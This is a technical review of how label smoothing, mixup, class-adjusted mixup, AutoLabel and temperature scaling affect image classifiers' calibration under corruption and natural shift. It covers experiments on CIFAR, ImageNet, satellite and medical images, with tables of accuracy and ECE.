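Some training methods change a network's confidence far more than its accuracy. They soften the training labels, so the network no longer learns to be nearly certain of every answer. These methods can improve or worsen calibration by many points, often while accuracy changes by one point or less, which would not happen if calibration simply followed accuracy.

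### Softer training labels

An ordinary training label gives the true class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing moves some of that probability to the other classes. In the version that Roschewitz and colleagues describe, the new label is

$$\tilde{y} = (1-s)\,y + \frac{s}{C},$$

where $y$ is the ordinary label, $C$ the number of classes and $s$ the amount of smoothing, typically between 0.01 and 0.1. With ten classes and $s = 0.1$, the true class gets 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01.

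The classification loss is lowest when the network's probabilities match the average label. If 60% of the images of some ambiguous kind are frogs, their average smoothed label for frog is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.01 = 0.55, so a network that fits its labels perfectly assigns frog a probability of 55% and is underconfident by 5 points. On images that are always frogs, it assigns 91% and is underconfident by 9 points. This downward bias can cancel part of the overconfidence that networks trained on ordinary labels often show on new images.

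Mixup softens labels differently, by blending two pictures and their labels. A blend of 70% frog and 30% truck gets a label of 70% frog and 30% truck. Mixup draws the blending weight from a Beta(α, α) distribution. When α is close to zero, almost every blend is nearly identical to one of the two originals. When α is 1, all weights are equally likely, and the larger of the two label probabilities averages 75%.

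*On Mixup Training* (2019) reported that mixup improved calibration as well as accuracy, and suggested two reasons. Blended images make it harder for a network to memorise its training set, and soft labels keep it from driving the training error to zero. Less memorisation could improve both accuracy and calibration, whereas soft labels act on confidence directly.

### Ensembles that gain accuracy and lose calibration

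Wen and colleagues found that mixup improved calibration in single networks but worsened it in ensembles. They trained Wide ResNets with α = 1 and tested three kinds of ensemble: BatchEnsemble with four members, Monte Carlo dropout with 20 passes, and four separately trained networks. On clean CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, mixup raised both accuracy and ECE for all three.

The table gives the BatchEnsemble results, averaged over five random seeds. Each cell shows accuracy and then ECE, in percent. The last column is for the correction that Wen and colleagues proposed, described below.

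| Test images | Ordinary labels | Mixup | Class-adjusted mixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 96.2 / 1.8 | 97.0 / 6.4 | 96.9 / 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 77.5 / 12.9 | 80.0 / 9.3 | 81.1 / 9.7 |
| CIFAR-100, clean | 81.9 / 2.8 | 83.1 / 9.7 | 83.0 / 2.3 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 54.1 / 19.1 | 59.3 / 8.8 | 59.7 / 8.9 |

On clean CIFAR-100 images, mixup made the ensemble 1.3 points more accurate but more than tripled its ECE. If calibration tended to improve with accuracy, as the statistical reading of the by-product claim holds, ECE should have fallen.

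The cause was underconfidence. When Wen and colleagues compared accuracy with confidence bin by bin, only the models trained with mixup were underconfident on the clean test set, and the mixup ensemble was more underconfident than a single mixup network. This follows from averaging, which cannot raise mean confidence above the members' average. Suppose each member is right 80% of the time with a mean confidence of 75%. If the ensemble is right 82% of the time, its mean confidence is still at most 75%, so the extra accuracy worsens calibration by widening the gap from 5 points to at least 7.

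In Wen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ensembles, ECE also rose with the amount of label smoothing, most clearly at 0.2 and above. Two other estimators of calibration error, designed to be less biased than ECE, ranked the CIFAR-10 mixup models in the same order as ECE did. On ImageNet, mixup barely worsened BatchEnsemble's calibration, raising its ECE from 2.0% to 2.1% and its accuracy from 77.0% to 77.5%.

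The result mostly reverses on corrupted images. The ordinary ensemble is overconfident on them, so lower confidence helps. Mixup improved both accuracy and ECE on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C.

There are counterexamples on corrupted images too. When Wen and colleagues added mixup to AugMix in ensembles of four separately trained networks, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose by 0.5 points and ECE by 1.0. On CIFAR-100-C, accuracy rose by 1.1 points and ECE by 0.9. These differences are small, and with BatchEnsemble the same addition lowered ECE on CIFAR-100-C from 7.1% to 4.8%.

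*Diverse Ensembles Improve Calibration* (Stickland and Murray, 2020) reports a larger counterexample. It tested stochastic depth, which randomly drops some of a network's internal connections during training, on BatchEnsembles of four ResNeXt networks. On CIFAR-100-C, stochastic depth lowered classification error from 50.8% to 50.2% but raised ECE from 19.9% to 28.7%.

Stickland and Murray then gave each member a different amount of stochastic depth. Classification error hardly changed, at 50.0%, and ECE fell to 24.7%. Varying the strength of AugMix or adversarial perturbations between members also lowered ECE on both corrupted test sets, with no clear trend in classification error. With AugMix, ECE fell by only 0.1 points on CIFAR-10-C and 0.5 on CIFAR-100-C. This is probably because members trained differently disagree more, which lowers the confidence of their average, though Stickland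 and Murray did not measure this.

### Mixup for difficult classes only

Wen and colleagues corrected the underconfidence by using mixup selectively. After every pass through the training data, their method, CAMixup (class-adjusted mixup), uses 2,500 held-out images to compare accuracy with mean confidence for each class. In the next pass, it applies mixup only to classes on which the model is not underconfident. When training a BatchEnsemble on CIFAR-10, it applied mixup to cats and dogs in more than 80% of the 250 passes, and to cars and ships in fewer than 10%.

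On clean images, BatchEnsemble had a lower ECE with CAMixup than without mixup, and its accuracy was at most 0.2 points lower than with mixup. On corrupted images, its ECE was about the same with CAMixup as with mixup.

On CIFAR-10-C, CAMixup raised accuracy by 3.6 points over ordinary labels and lowered ECE by 3.2, so the accuracy gain could account for the entire drop in ECE. On CIFAR-100-C, it raised accuracy by 5.6 points and lowered ECE by 10.2. If both ensembles were overconfident in every bin, the remaining 4.6 points came from lower confidence on the corrupted images.

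The CAMixup ensemble's confidence seems to respond slightly more to corruption than the ordinary ensemble's, but the margin is smaller than the variation between random seeds. Mean confidence lies within one ECE of accuracy, as in earlier sections, so the CAMixup ensemble's mean confidence was at least 80.7% on clean CIFAR-100 images and at most 68.6% on corrupted ones, a fall of at least 12.1 points. Under the same assumption about overconfidence, the ordinary ensemble's confidence fell by at most 11.5 points, even though its accuracy fell further.

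The correction worked less well for separately trained networks. On clean CIFAR-100 images, CAMixup cut the mixup ensemble's ECE from 9.4% to 5.2%, but the ensemble without mixup had an ECE of 2.1%. On CIFAR-10-C, the mixup and CAMixup ensembles had nearly the same accuracy (83.3% and 83.0%), but their ECEs were 8.0% and 4.4%. CAMixup softens fewer labels, so it probably raised confidence. If so, the plain mixup ensemble was underconfident even on many of the corrupted images.

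### Labels that match the distortion

AutoLabel, the method of Qin and colleagues that improved AugMix on CIFAR-100-C, also adjusts the training labels. It is based on the idea that a badly distorted picture should have a less certain label than a clean one. Qin and colleagues group the altered training pictures by degree of distortion. For RandAug, the groups depend on which operation altered the picture and how strongly. For AugMix, they depend on the length of the chain of operations and the blending proportion.

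After each pass, AutoLabel updates each group's label from the network's results on held-out images with the same distortion:

$$\tilde{y}_{\text{new}} = \tilde{y}_{\text{old}} - \alpha \cdot \text{ECE} \cdot \text{sign}(\text{confidence} - \text{accuracy})$$

Here $\tilde{y}$ is the label probability of the true class and $\alpha$ is a step size. If the network is overconfident with an ECE of 0.10 and $\alpha$ is 0.02, the probability drops by 0.002. AutoLabel keeps this probability at or below 1 and no lower than the network's accuracy on those held-out images, and divides the remainder equally among the other classes.

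The table compares AutoLabel with a fixed amount of label smoothing. Changes are in percentage points, relative to the same augmentation with ordinary labels. A negative change in ECE is an improvement.

| Augmentation | Corrupted test set | Smoothing: accuracy | Smoothing: ECE | AutoLabel: accuracy | AutoLabel: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAug | CIFAR-100-C | +0.6 | −4.8 | +1.8 | −7.4 |
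| AugMix | CIFAR-100-C | +0.3 | −4.4 | +1.2 | −6.7 |
| RandAug | ImageNet-C | +0.1 | −0.9 | +0.5 | −1.3 |
| AugMix | ImageNet-C | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.4 | −0.7 |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10-C | −0.4 | −2.6 | −0.3 | −4.0 |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-100-C | −0.2 | −6.8 | +1.8 | −7.3 |

In every row the calibration gain is larger than the accuracy gain, and in three cases ECE fell even though accuracy fell too, so accuracy gains cannot be the main reason calibration improved.

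Fixed label smoothing, which ignores how distorted an image is, achieved about two thirds of AutoLabel's gain for RandAug and AugMix on CIFAR-100-C. So most of the benefit there came from softening the labels rather than from matching the softness to the distortion.

The gains on ImageNet-C are much smaller. Qin and colleagues suspected that ImageNet's large training set leaves less room for improvement, and tested this by training on random subsets of it. Calibration with ordinary labels got much worse, and AutoLabel's advantage grew.

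AutoLabel improved mixup's calibration only slightly on corrupted images. With strong mixing, it cut a single network's ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images from 5.3% to 0.6%, but on CIFAR-10-C, ECE fell only from 8.8% to 8.5%. On CIFAR-100-C, ECE fell by 1.2 points while accuracy rose by 1.3, so the accuracy gain alone could explain the drop in ECE.

### How underconfidence can look like robustness

A method that lowers confidence can reduce ECE on corrupted images without making confidence more informative. Suppose a network is overconfident by $g$ points in every bin, and a training method lowers every confidence by $b$ points without changing accuracy. ECE goes from $g$ to $|g - b|$, so it falls whenever $g > b/2$. Overconfidence usually grows with corruption severity, so any fixed cut in confidence will eventually lower ECE.

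| Image quality | Original gap | Original ECE | Gap after a 12-point cut | ECE after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | +2 | 2 | −10 | 10 |
| Moderate corruption | +8 | 8 | −4 | 4 |
| Severe corruption | +20 | 20 | +8 | 8 |

In this invented example, lowering the network's confidence halves ECE under moderate corruption and more than halves it under severe corruption. The altered network seems to become better calibrated as the images get worse, but its confidence falls no faster than the original network's, and its ECE on clean images is five times as high.

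Minderer and colleagues observed this pattern in EfficientNet-NoisyStudent. For each network and test set, they found the best-fitting temperature, which is above 1 when the network is overconfident and below 1 when it is underconfident. For most families this temperature was slightly above 1 on clean ImageNet images and rose with corruption severity, but for NoisyStudent it was below 1 on clean images. After they fitted one temperature per network on clean images, NoisyStudent's apparent improvement disappeared and its ECE rose with severity, as in every other family.

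NoisyStudent was also the only family in the study trained with label smoothing. To test whether smoothing was the cause, Minderer and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B4 networks on ImageNet with different amounts of it and measured their ECE on ImageNet-C. Before temperature scaling, networks with some smoothing were the best calibrated, and the best amount depended on the corruption severity. After temperature scaling on clean images, the network without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. Results for ResNets were similar.

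Minderer and colleagues concluded that label smoothing only biases confidence, much as temperature scaling does, but without being tuned to a calibration target. They recommend training without label smoothing and fitting a temperature afterwards.

Smoothing may do more harm than a badly chosen temperature, since the smoothed networks were still worse after scaling. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (2024) offers a possible explanation. Compared with ordinary labels, the smoothed labels defined above add a downward push of $s(1 - 1/C)$ on the network's top score during training if the prediction is right, and an upward push of $s/C$ if it is wrong. For ten classes and $s = 0.1$, these are 0.09 and 0.01.

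Label smoothing limits the network's scores mainly on inputs it classifies correctly. This brings the confidence of right and wrong predictions closer together, which worsens refinement. Temperature scaling divides all scores by the same number whether the prediction is right or wrong, so we cannot expect it to restore the separation.

### Whether a gain independent of accuracy is an improvement

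The label-smoothing experiment shows that a calibration gain can be independent of accuracy and still be of little use. The smoothed network's probabilities were better calibrated on the corrupted images. This would help someone who expected only images of that severity, but they could do at least as well by keeping the unsmoothed network and choosing a higher temperature. Neither option helps if the severity is unknown in advance. Confidence would then need to fall when accuracy falls, and no single temperature can ensure that.

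Mixup in a BatchEnsemble looks largely like a fixed cut in confidence. On CIFAR-100, it raised ECE by 6.9 points on clean images and lowered it by 10.3 points on corrupted ones. CAMixup's results are harder to explain this way, because it kept nearly all of the gain on corrupted images and also improved calibration on clean ones.

AutoLabel also improved calibration on both clean and corrupted images, cutting AugMix's ECE on clean CIFAR-100 images from 4.5% to 1.8%. But a higher temperature would also help a network that is overconfident on both. Qin and colleagues compared AutoLabel with ordinary labels and label smoothing but not with temperature scaling, so it is unclear how much of its advantage a single temperature would have matched.

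Evidence conflicts on whether mixup still improves calibration after temperature scaling. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) confirmed an earlier finding that, after temperature scaling, networks trained with mixup can be worse calibrated than ordinary ones. In *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (2023), however, mixup networks remained better calibrated, even though temperature scaling usually helped ordinary networks and barely changed the mixup ones.

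The studies may disagree because their data differ. The second study concerns classes that overlap, and its experiments include mislabelled training examples. A network that learns to be certain about such examples is overconfident because their labels are partly random, and its calibration errors may be too uneven for a single temperature to fix. Standard image benchmarks have mostly unambiguous labels, so soft labels have less to correct there.

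### Work since 2025

Two 2025 papers, *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* and *Deep Neural Network Calibration by Reducing Classifier Shift with Stochastic Masking*, treat mixup's effect on calibration as a known trade-off. Both discuss how sensitive calibration is to the mixing strength and propose training methods meant to reduce the problem. Both report low ECE under severe shifts, the first on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and the second on their corrupted versions. They support this with plots of ECE alone, which cannot show how much of the advantage comes from accuracy.

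*Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* reports both accuracy and ECE, and its results show how underconfident strong mixing can make a model. The table lists them for an 18-layer ResNet, in percent.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean: accuracy / ECE | CIFAR-100-C: accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.7 / 3.3 | 49.4 / 27.0 |
| Mixup | 95.6 / 14.0 | 53.3 / 11.6 |
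| NoisyMix | 95.6 / 20.2 | 71.6 / 21.9 |

NoisyMix, which also injects noise, raised accuracy on CIFAR-100-C by 22.2 points but lowered ECE by only 5.1 points, to 21.9%. If the ordinary network was overconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was 76.4%. At that confidence, NoisyMix would have been overconfident by only about 5 points overall. Its much higher ECE suggests that it lowered confidence far too much.

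On clean CIFAR-10 images, the published numbers show that the model was underconfident. Overconfident bins can contribute no more to ECE than the classification error, which was 4.4%, so at least 15.9 of the 20.2 points of ECE came from underconfidence, and mean confidence was at most 84.1%. The paper's remedy, which penalises a loss that changes sharply when the training data change slightly, lowered this ECE to 8.5% with accuracy almost unchanged. Mean confidence was then at least 87.2%, so the remedy improved calibration by raising confidence.

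It also reduced ECE on corrupted images in all six comparisons, which covered three mixing methods on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. Accuracy changed by at most 1.5 points. For plain mixup on CIFAR-10-C, ECE fell from 12.4% to 7.3% and accuracy rose by 1.5 points.

Roschewitz and colleagues tested label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation, which adds a loss term that rewards less certain predictions. Among the five training methods they compared, this combination gave the best-calibrated probabilities under their realistic shifts without correction after training.

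That advantage mattered little once they recalibrated the networks on held-out data, and they advise that methods like label smoothing are unnecessary after this step. They also found that better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on ordinary images, as one would expect if many of the methods mainly lower confidence.

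## Large pretrained models on photographs, satellite images and medical images

Most of the evidence so far comes from networks that researchers trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet for their studies. Many image classifiers now start from a large network that someone else pretrained on many more images. Practitioners then fine-tune it on their own data, or keep it fixed and train only a small final layer.

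Six studies measure calibration in large pretrained models. Three of them apply synthetic corruption to photographs, satellite images and medical images. The other three use only natural changes, such as pictures from a different hospital, so they are less direct evidence about blurred or noisy images.

### Six ImageNet networks

Hekler and colleagues compared three networks that they call current-generation, with designs from 2022 and 2023, and three that they call traditional.

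| Network | Group | Training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Traditional | ImageNet |
| Swin-S3-B | Traditional | ImageNet |
| ViT-B/16 | Traditional | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet |
| BEiT-B/16 | Current | ImageNet-22k, first by filling in hidden parts of pictures and then with labels, then ImageNet |
| EVA-S/14 | Current | ImageNet-22k by filling in hidden parts of pictures, then ImageNet |
| ConvNeXt-B | Current | ImageNet-22k, then ImageNet |

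They fitted temperatures on a tenth of the ImageNet validation images and tested on the rest. They also tested on 95 corrupted sets, covering 19 types of corruption at five severities, which left out corrupted copies of the images used for fitting. Two more test sets, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, had natural changes.

On clean images, the more accurate networks were worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while the ViT had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. ConvNeXt was underconfident. If it was underconfident in every bin, its mean confidence was 76.8%.

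Temperature scaling reversed the calibration ranking, cutting ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the ViT's to 0.021 without changing accuracy. So ConvNeXt, the more accurate network, had been worse calibrated only because its overall confidence was too low, which a single temperature could correct.

Under natural shifts, as under corruption, ECE fell in the current networks and rose in the older ones. From clean ImageNet to ImageNetV2, the decreases were between 0.022 and 0.037, and the increases were between 0.016 and 0.051.

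These results contradict the statistical reading of the by-product claim, since lower accuracy came with lower ECE. They are consistent with the arithmetical reading, because underconfidence makes a network's calibration look better under shift, as it did for networks trained with label smoothing.

ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even on severely corrupted images, so an augmentation that corrected its mistakes on those images without changing its confidence would raise its ECE.

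Hekler and colleagues suggest that architecture, the amount and variety of pretraining data, and heavier augmentation and regularisation could make the current networks underconfident, but they did not test these causes. A larger pretraining set alone seems an unlikely explanation, because the ViT had one too. Augmentation is plausible because methods such as CutMix soften the labels, but testing it would require retraining the networks and changing one factor at a time. With only six networks, the split between generations could also reflect which models were chosen.

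### Why recalibration fails under severe corruption

Hekler and colleagues fitted four recalibration methods on clean images. Besides temperature scaling, they used a blend of scaled, unscaled and uniform probabilities, and two methods that fit a flexible curve from confidence to accuracy. All four worked well for the current networks on clean images and at severities 1 and 2, but much less well at higher severities. All four raised EVA's ECE at severities 4 and 5.

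A simple model explains this. It works like the fixed cut in confidence from the previous section, except that here the temperature raises confidence. Suppose a network is underconfident by $u$ points on clean images, and corruption raises its signed confidence gap by $s$ points. If recalibration adds $u$ points to every confidence, ECE on the corrupted images is $|s - u|$ without recalibration and $s$ with it, as long as the gap has the same sign in every bin.

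Recalibration therefore increases ECE under corruption when $s$ exceeds $u/2$. If a network is underconfident by 8 points on clean images and corruption raises its confidence relative to its accuracy by 6 points, its ECE on corrupted images is 2 without recalibration and 6 with it.

The model fits the other results too. ConvNeXt stayed underconfident under severe shift, which corresponds to $s$ below $u$. Recalibration helped it on ImageNetV2 but harmed it on ImageNet-A, and harm is expected once $s$ lies between $u/2$ and $u$. ResNet and ViT were overconfident from the start, so their temperatures lowered confidence, which also helps under shift. Recalibration improved both networks on both natural test sets.

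Underconfidence does not fully explain why the current networks are better calibrated under shift. After recalibration, they still had lower ECE than the traditional networks on the natural shifts, even the severe one. But the current networks are also more accurate, so the comparison does not control for accuracy, and Hekler and colleagues do not report the mean confidence needed to separate the two effects.

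### The usual pattern returns on skin images

In the same study, Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT on four medical datasets. One of them, HAM10000, has 10,015 close-up photographs of skin lesions in seven classes. They altered its test images with 15 synthetic corruptions at five severities. Some were general, such as noise and blur, and others imitated problems of clinical photographs, such as black corners or writing on the picture.

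Here, ECE rose together with classification error in all four networks, including the two that had become better calibrated under corruption on ImageNet. ConvNeXt had the highest accuracy and the lowest ECE under corruption. BEiT lost the least accuracy, and its ECE rose the least.

This result fits the by-product claim, though it comes from only four networks and one dataset. It also shows that a network's behaviour on ImageNet-C does not carry over to a new task. Because the architectures were the same in both experiments, Hekler and colleagues infer that the unusual pattern on ImageNet comes from training, in particular from pretraining on very similar pictures.

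### Sixteen encoders on satellite images

The satellite-image study *Beyond Accuracy* (August 2026) has a cleaner design for comparing models. It kept 16 encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, fixed and trained a linear layer on top of each to classify the pictures. Eight encoders had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven from ordinary photographs, and one used random filters as a baseline.

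The classification tests used four datasets with 10 to 45 classes. The researchers applied three corruptions at five severities each:

- Cloud and shadow covered from about 20% of the pixels to all of them.
- Sensor noise imitated the random errors of a satellite's detector.
- Motion blur smeared the picture horizontally over 3 to 21 pixels.

The table gives averages over the 16 encoders. The accuracies are from the paper, and the ECE column averages its published values. The last column, calculated for this report, adds accuracy and ECE to give the highest possible mean confidence.

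| Test images | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Sensor noise, severity 3 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Sensor noise, severity 5 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

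Calibration and accuracy worsened together under corruption. Almost every encoder was overconfident on corrupted images, so the true mean confidences are probably close to the values in the last column. If so, mean confidence stayed between 65% and 79% in all six corrupted conditions, while accuracy ranged from 66% down to 8%. Confidence changed a little under corruption, but most of the rise in ECE came from falling accuracy.

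Even here, calibration did not depend on accuracy alone. The encoders averaged 15% accuracy under both severe cloud and moderate noise, but their ECE was 9 points higher under noise.

Comparing encoders on the same corrupted images tests more directly whether calibration gains merely follow accuracy gains. Kendall's rank correlation between accuracy and calibration was about 0.4 to 0.6 in most conditions, which means that the more accurate of two encoders was also the better calibrated in 70% to 80% of pairs. Under the most severe noise the correlation was about zero, but accuracy was then close to chance, so ranking encoders by accuracy meant little.

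Accuracy on clean images predicted ECE under corruption less well, with a correlation of only 0.27 at cloud severity 3. The correlation for clean ECE was 0.07. The encoders Swin-Tiny and ViT-B/16, both pretrained on photographs, had the same clean accuracy of 83.5%, but their ECEs at cloud severity 3 were 0.09 and 0.28.

Swin-Tiny's low ECE under cloud is probably partly due to underconfidence. Its clean ECE, 0.064, was the highest of all 16 encoders. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images raised its ECE at cloud severity 3 by 0.069, to about 0.16, as would happen if the scaling had made it more confident. EVA behaved the same way on ImageNet-C. But 0.16 is well below the ECE of most of the other encoders, so underconfidence explains only part of Swin-Tiny's advantage.

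### Whether the accuracy losses were equal

In *Beyond Accuracy*, encoders trained on satellite images were about as well calibrated as general encoders on clean images, but far more overconfident under cloud.

| Datasets | Encoders | Clean accuracy | Clean ECE | ECE, cloud severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | Satellite-trained | 0.847 | 0.034 | 0.40 |
| All four | General | 0.839 | 0.038 | 0.24 |
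| Two RGB datasets | Satellite-trained | 0.884 | 0.023 | 0.44 |
| Two RGB datasets | General | 0.917 | 0.024 | 0.25 |

The rows for the two RGB datasets give the fairer comparison because every encoder received the same ordinary colour images. The other two datasets include infrared and other bands, and the researchers chose for each encoder whichever bands gave it the higher accuracy.

The published figures do not establish that the two groups were equally accurate under cloud. If they were, the gap between 0.44 and 0.25 would be strong evidence against the claim that calibration gains merely follow accuracy gains. On clean RGB images, the satellite-trained encoders were 3.3 points less accurate. The paper gives no accuracy for either group at cloud severity 3, and it plots each encoder's accuracy at each severity only as an average over all four datasets.

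If both groups were overconfident in every bin and had the same mean confidence, that gap would require the satellite-trained encoders to be 19 points less accurate. If the accuracy difference were 3 points, as on clean images, the other 16 points would have to come from a difference in confidence.

Other figures make a 19-point accuracy difference look unlikely. The researchers report that, averaged over all datasets, corruptions and severities, the satellite-trained encoders were "slightly below" the general ones in accuracy. They say the margin varied by dataset but give no number. Averaging the published ECE values over the same conditions gives about 0.39 for the satellite-trained encoders and 0.24 for the general ones. Both groups are overconfident, so a small difference in accuracy cannot explain a 15-point gap in ECE, and most of that gap must come from confidence. This does not prove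 the same for the two RGB datasets at one severity of cloud.

A second experiment gave a similar result. The researchers had 15 of the encoders label every pixel of images from five other datasets, with noise and blur but no synthetic cloud. Labelling quality fell by similar amounts for the satellite-trained and general encoders. Under blur, ECE at severity 5 averaged 4.75 times its clean value for the satellite-trained encoders and 3.47 times for the general ones. Under noise, the ratios were 8.30 and 7.34, a difference smaller than the spread among encoders.

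The researchers suggest that a model may stay confident on corrupted images because corruption barely changes the numbers reaching its final layer. They measured how similar each encoder's representation of a set of images was before and after corruption, on a scale where 1 means the images' relative positions did not change. Satellite-trained encoders averaged about 0.82 and general ones 0.61. With satellite-trained encoders, 14% of predictions were wrong, made with over 90% confidence, and on images whose representation had moved more than the median, compared with 6% for general encoders.

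This evidence is a correlation across a few encoders. One satellite-trained encoder, Panopticon, was also rigid, with a similarity of 0.79, yet it made the fewest such errors of any encoder. The two groups also differ in architecture, size and training recipe. Augmentation may matter too, because general encoders are often pretrained on blurred and colour-shifted images, while many satellite encoders are pretrained mostly on cropped, flipped or partly hidden ones. The lack of cloudy images in satellite pretraining cannot fully explain the gap, which also appeared under blur and noise.

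### Changing only the final layer

The same study also changed how the encoders' outputs are turned into probabilities, which comes closer to holding accuracy fixed. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images barely changed ECE under cloud. At severity 3, average ECE went from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite-trained encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the general ones. Averaging five linear layers trained with different random seeds helped some encoders and harmed others. At severity 5, it lowered ECE by 0.182 for the satellite encoder OLMo-Base and raised it by 0.027 for Prithvi, another satellite encoder.

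The largest change came from replacing the linear layer with a Gaussian process, which averages its predictions over a range of plausible functions and is therefore usually less confident on unfamiliar inputs. The replacement roughly halved ECE under severe cloud at comparable accuracy, but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

Accuracy hardly changed, so the calibration gain under cloud cannot be a by-product of higher accuracy. A fixed cut in confidence, as with label smoothing, does not explain it either, because the Gaussian process lowered confidence more on cloudy images than on clean ones. At cloud severity 5 the linear layers had a mean ECE of about 0.50, so halving it at the same accuracy means lowering mean confidence by roughly 25 points. On clean images, confidence was within 3.6 points of accuracy for the linear layer and within 10.8 points for the Gaussian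 process, so if their accuracies were equal, the cut there was at most 14.4 points.

That is what a useful method should do, but a higher temperature could have a similar effect. Dividing the scores by a larger number changes nearly certain predictions less than moderately confident ones, and clean images have more nearly certain predictions. The researchers fitted temperatures only on clean images, so they did not test a temperature high enough to match the Gaussian process under cloud. They present the method as exploratory because it takes more resources to train and needed careful tuning.

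None of this restores the use of confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. On clean images, discarding the least confident 10% of predictions raised accuracy on the rest. As corruption severity increased, this gain shrank to zero, and for a few encoders it became slightly negative.

### Medical images under synthetic changes

In *CRS-Bench*, Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared 15 pretrained encoders on photographs of skin lesions, photographs of the retina and chest X-rays. As in the satellite study, they kept the encoders fixed and trained a simple classifier on top. They altered the images with blur, JPEG compression, lower contrast, noise like that in MRI scans, and cropping, each at three severities. Two encoders accept only chest X-rays and have no results on retinal images, which leaves 43 combinations of encoder and dataset.

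Across these 43 combinations, loss of discrimination under corruption correlated with loss of calibration at $r = 0.63$, so either loss accounts for only about 40% of the variation in the other.

However, discrimination here means AUROC, not accuracy. For a given condition, AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a model gives three sick patients disease probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and three healthy ones 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. AUROC is perfect, and so is accuracy if the model predicts disease above 0.5. If blur raises the sick patients' scores to 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95 and the healthy ones' to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, AUROC is still perfect, but accuracy drops to 50%.

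Lin and colleagues found that two medical encoders, MedGemma and MedSigLIP, still discriminated well on corrupted skin images, while their ECE rose by 0.113 and 0.094. Their accuracy may also have fallen, so a rise in ECE at a steady AUROC doesn't show that calibration worsened independently of accuracy. The correlation of 0.63 is therefore weak evidence for or against the claim that calibration gains are a by-product of accuracy gains, but it does show that AUROC alone can miss a serious loss of calibration.

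The relation between discrimination and calibration also varied between datasets. Lin and colleagues ranked the encoders by AUROC and by ECE, and on retinal images the encoders with better discrimination tended to be better calibrated (rank correlation 0.76). There was no relation on skin images (−0.03) and a weak one in the opposite direction on chest X-rays (−0.28).

Recalibration separated calibration from discrimination more clearly. In six tests on held-out data, fitting a temperature or a more flexible correction lowered ECE by 54% to 77% with almost no change in AUROC. Lin and colleagues also applied classifiers trained on chest X-rays from one hospital to X-rays from another, to compare how well the encoders kept their discrimination under a natural shift. This comparison is separate from the correlation of 0.63.

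### Natural changes between medical datasets

In *MVC-Bench*, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) trained on one medical dataset and tested on others with different cameras, staining or patients, and they used no synthetic corruption. The models are vision-language models such as CLIP, which match a picture to a written description of each class. They kept these models fixed and tuned only a short piece of the text input, using 16 examples per class.

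Sharifdeen and colleagues computed the correlation between accuracy and ECE across datasets for each model and calibration method. A negative correlation means that higher accuracy went with better calibration, as expected if calibration gains merely follow accuracy gains. Temperature scaling and two training losses, MDCA and MBLS, often gave negative correlations, while one penalty-based training method consistently gave positive ones. The sign varied among general-purpose CLIP models, and they conclude that accuracy and calibration have no universal relation.

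The individual correlations in this analysis are weak evidence. Those for the X-ray models were exactly +1 or −1 because there were too few datasets, and any two points lie on a straight line. Correlations across datasets also reflect differences in both difficulty and number of classes.

The study's results for its own training method, MCM, are more informative because they include several comparisons at nearly equal accuracy. MCM adds a loss that widens the margin between the true class's score and the others while limiting how much that margin varies. In six of the 12 settings, accuracy on the shifted datasets changed by about one percentage point or less. The table gives accuracy and ECE for those six, in percent.

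| Model and images | Without MCM: accuracy / ECE | With MCM: accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16, retina | 32.9 / 33.7 | 33.4 / 20.1 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, retina | 52.3 / 15.1 | 51.3 / 10.3 |
| BioMedCLIP, retina | 59.5 / 15.1 | 59.3 / 12.9 |
| MedCLIP, chest X-ray | 79.2 / 29.0 | 79.2 / 28.0 |
| PLIP, tissue samples | 52.8 / 18.6 | 53.9 / 22.4 |
| QuiltNet, tissue samples | 46.5 / 28.2 | 46.8 / 33.6 |

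In the first row, ECE fell by 13.6 points while accuracy rose by half a point, so nearly all of the gain came from changes in confidence. In the last two rows, ECE rose although accuracy rose slightly. Accuracy does not determine calibration in these models. But the figures are averages over the target datasets, so equal average accuracy may hide differences on individual datasets. MCM's hyperparameters were the same throughout. The researchers designed MCM to counter underconfidence, and they attribute its failures on tissue samples to overconfidence there.

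### Natural shifts beyond medicine

Roschewitz and colleagues found that classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models, such as CLIP and DINOv2, were better calibrated under natural shifts than networks trained from scratch. They were also better calibrated on ordinary images, whichever calibration method the researchers used. But pretraining may also make classifiers more accurate on shifted images, so this result alone does not show whether calibration improved more than the accuracy gain would explain.

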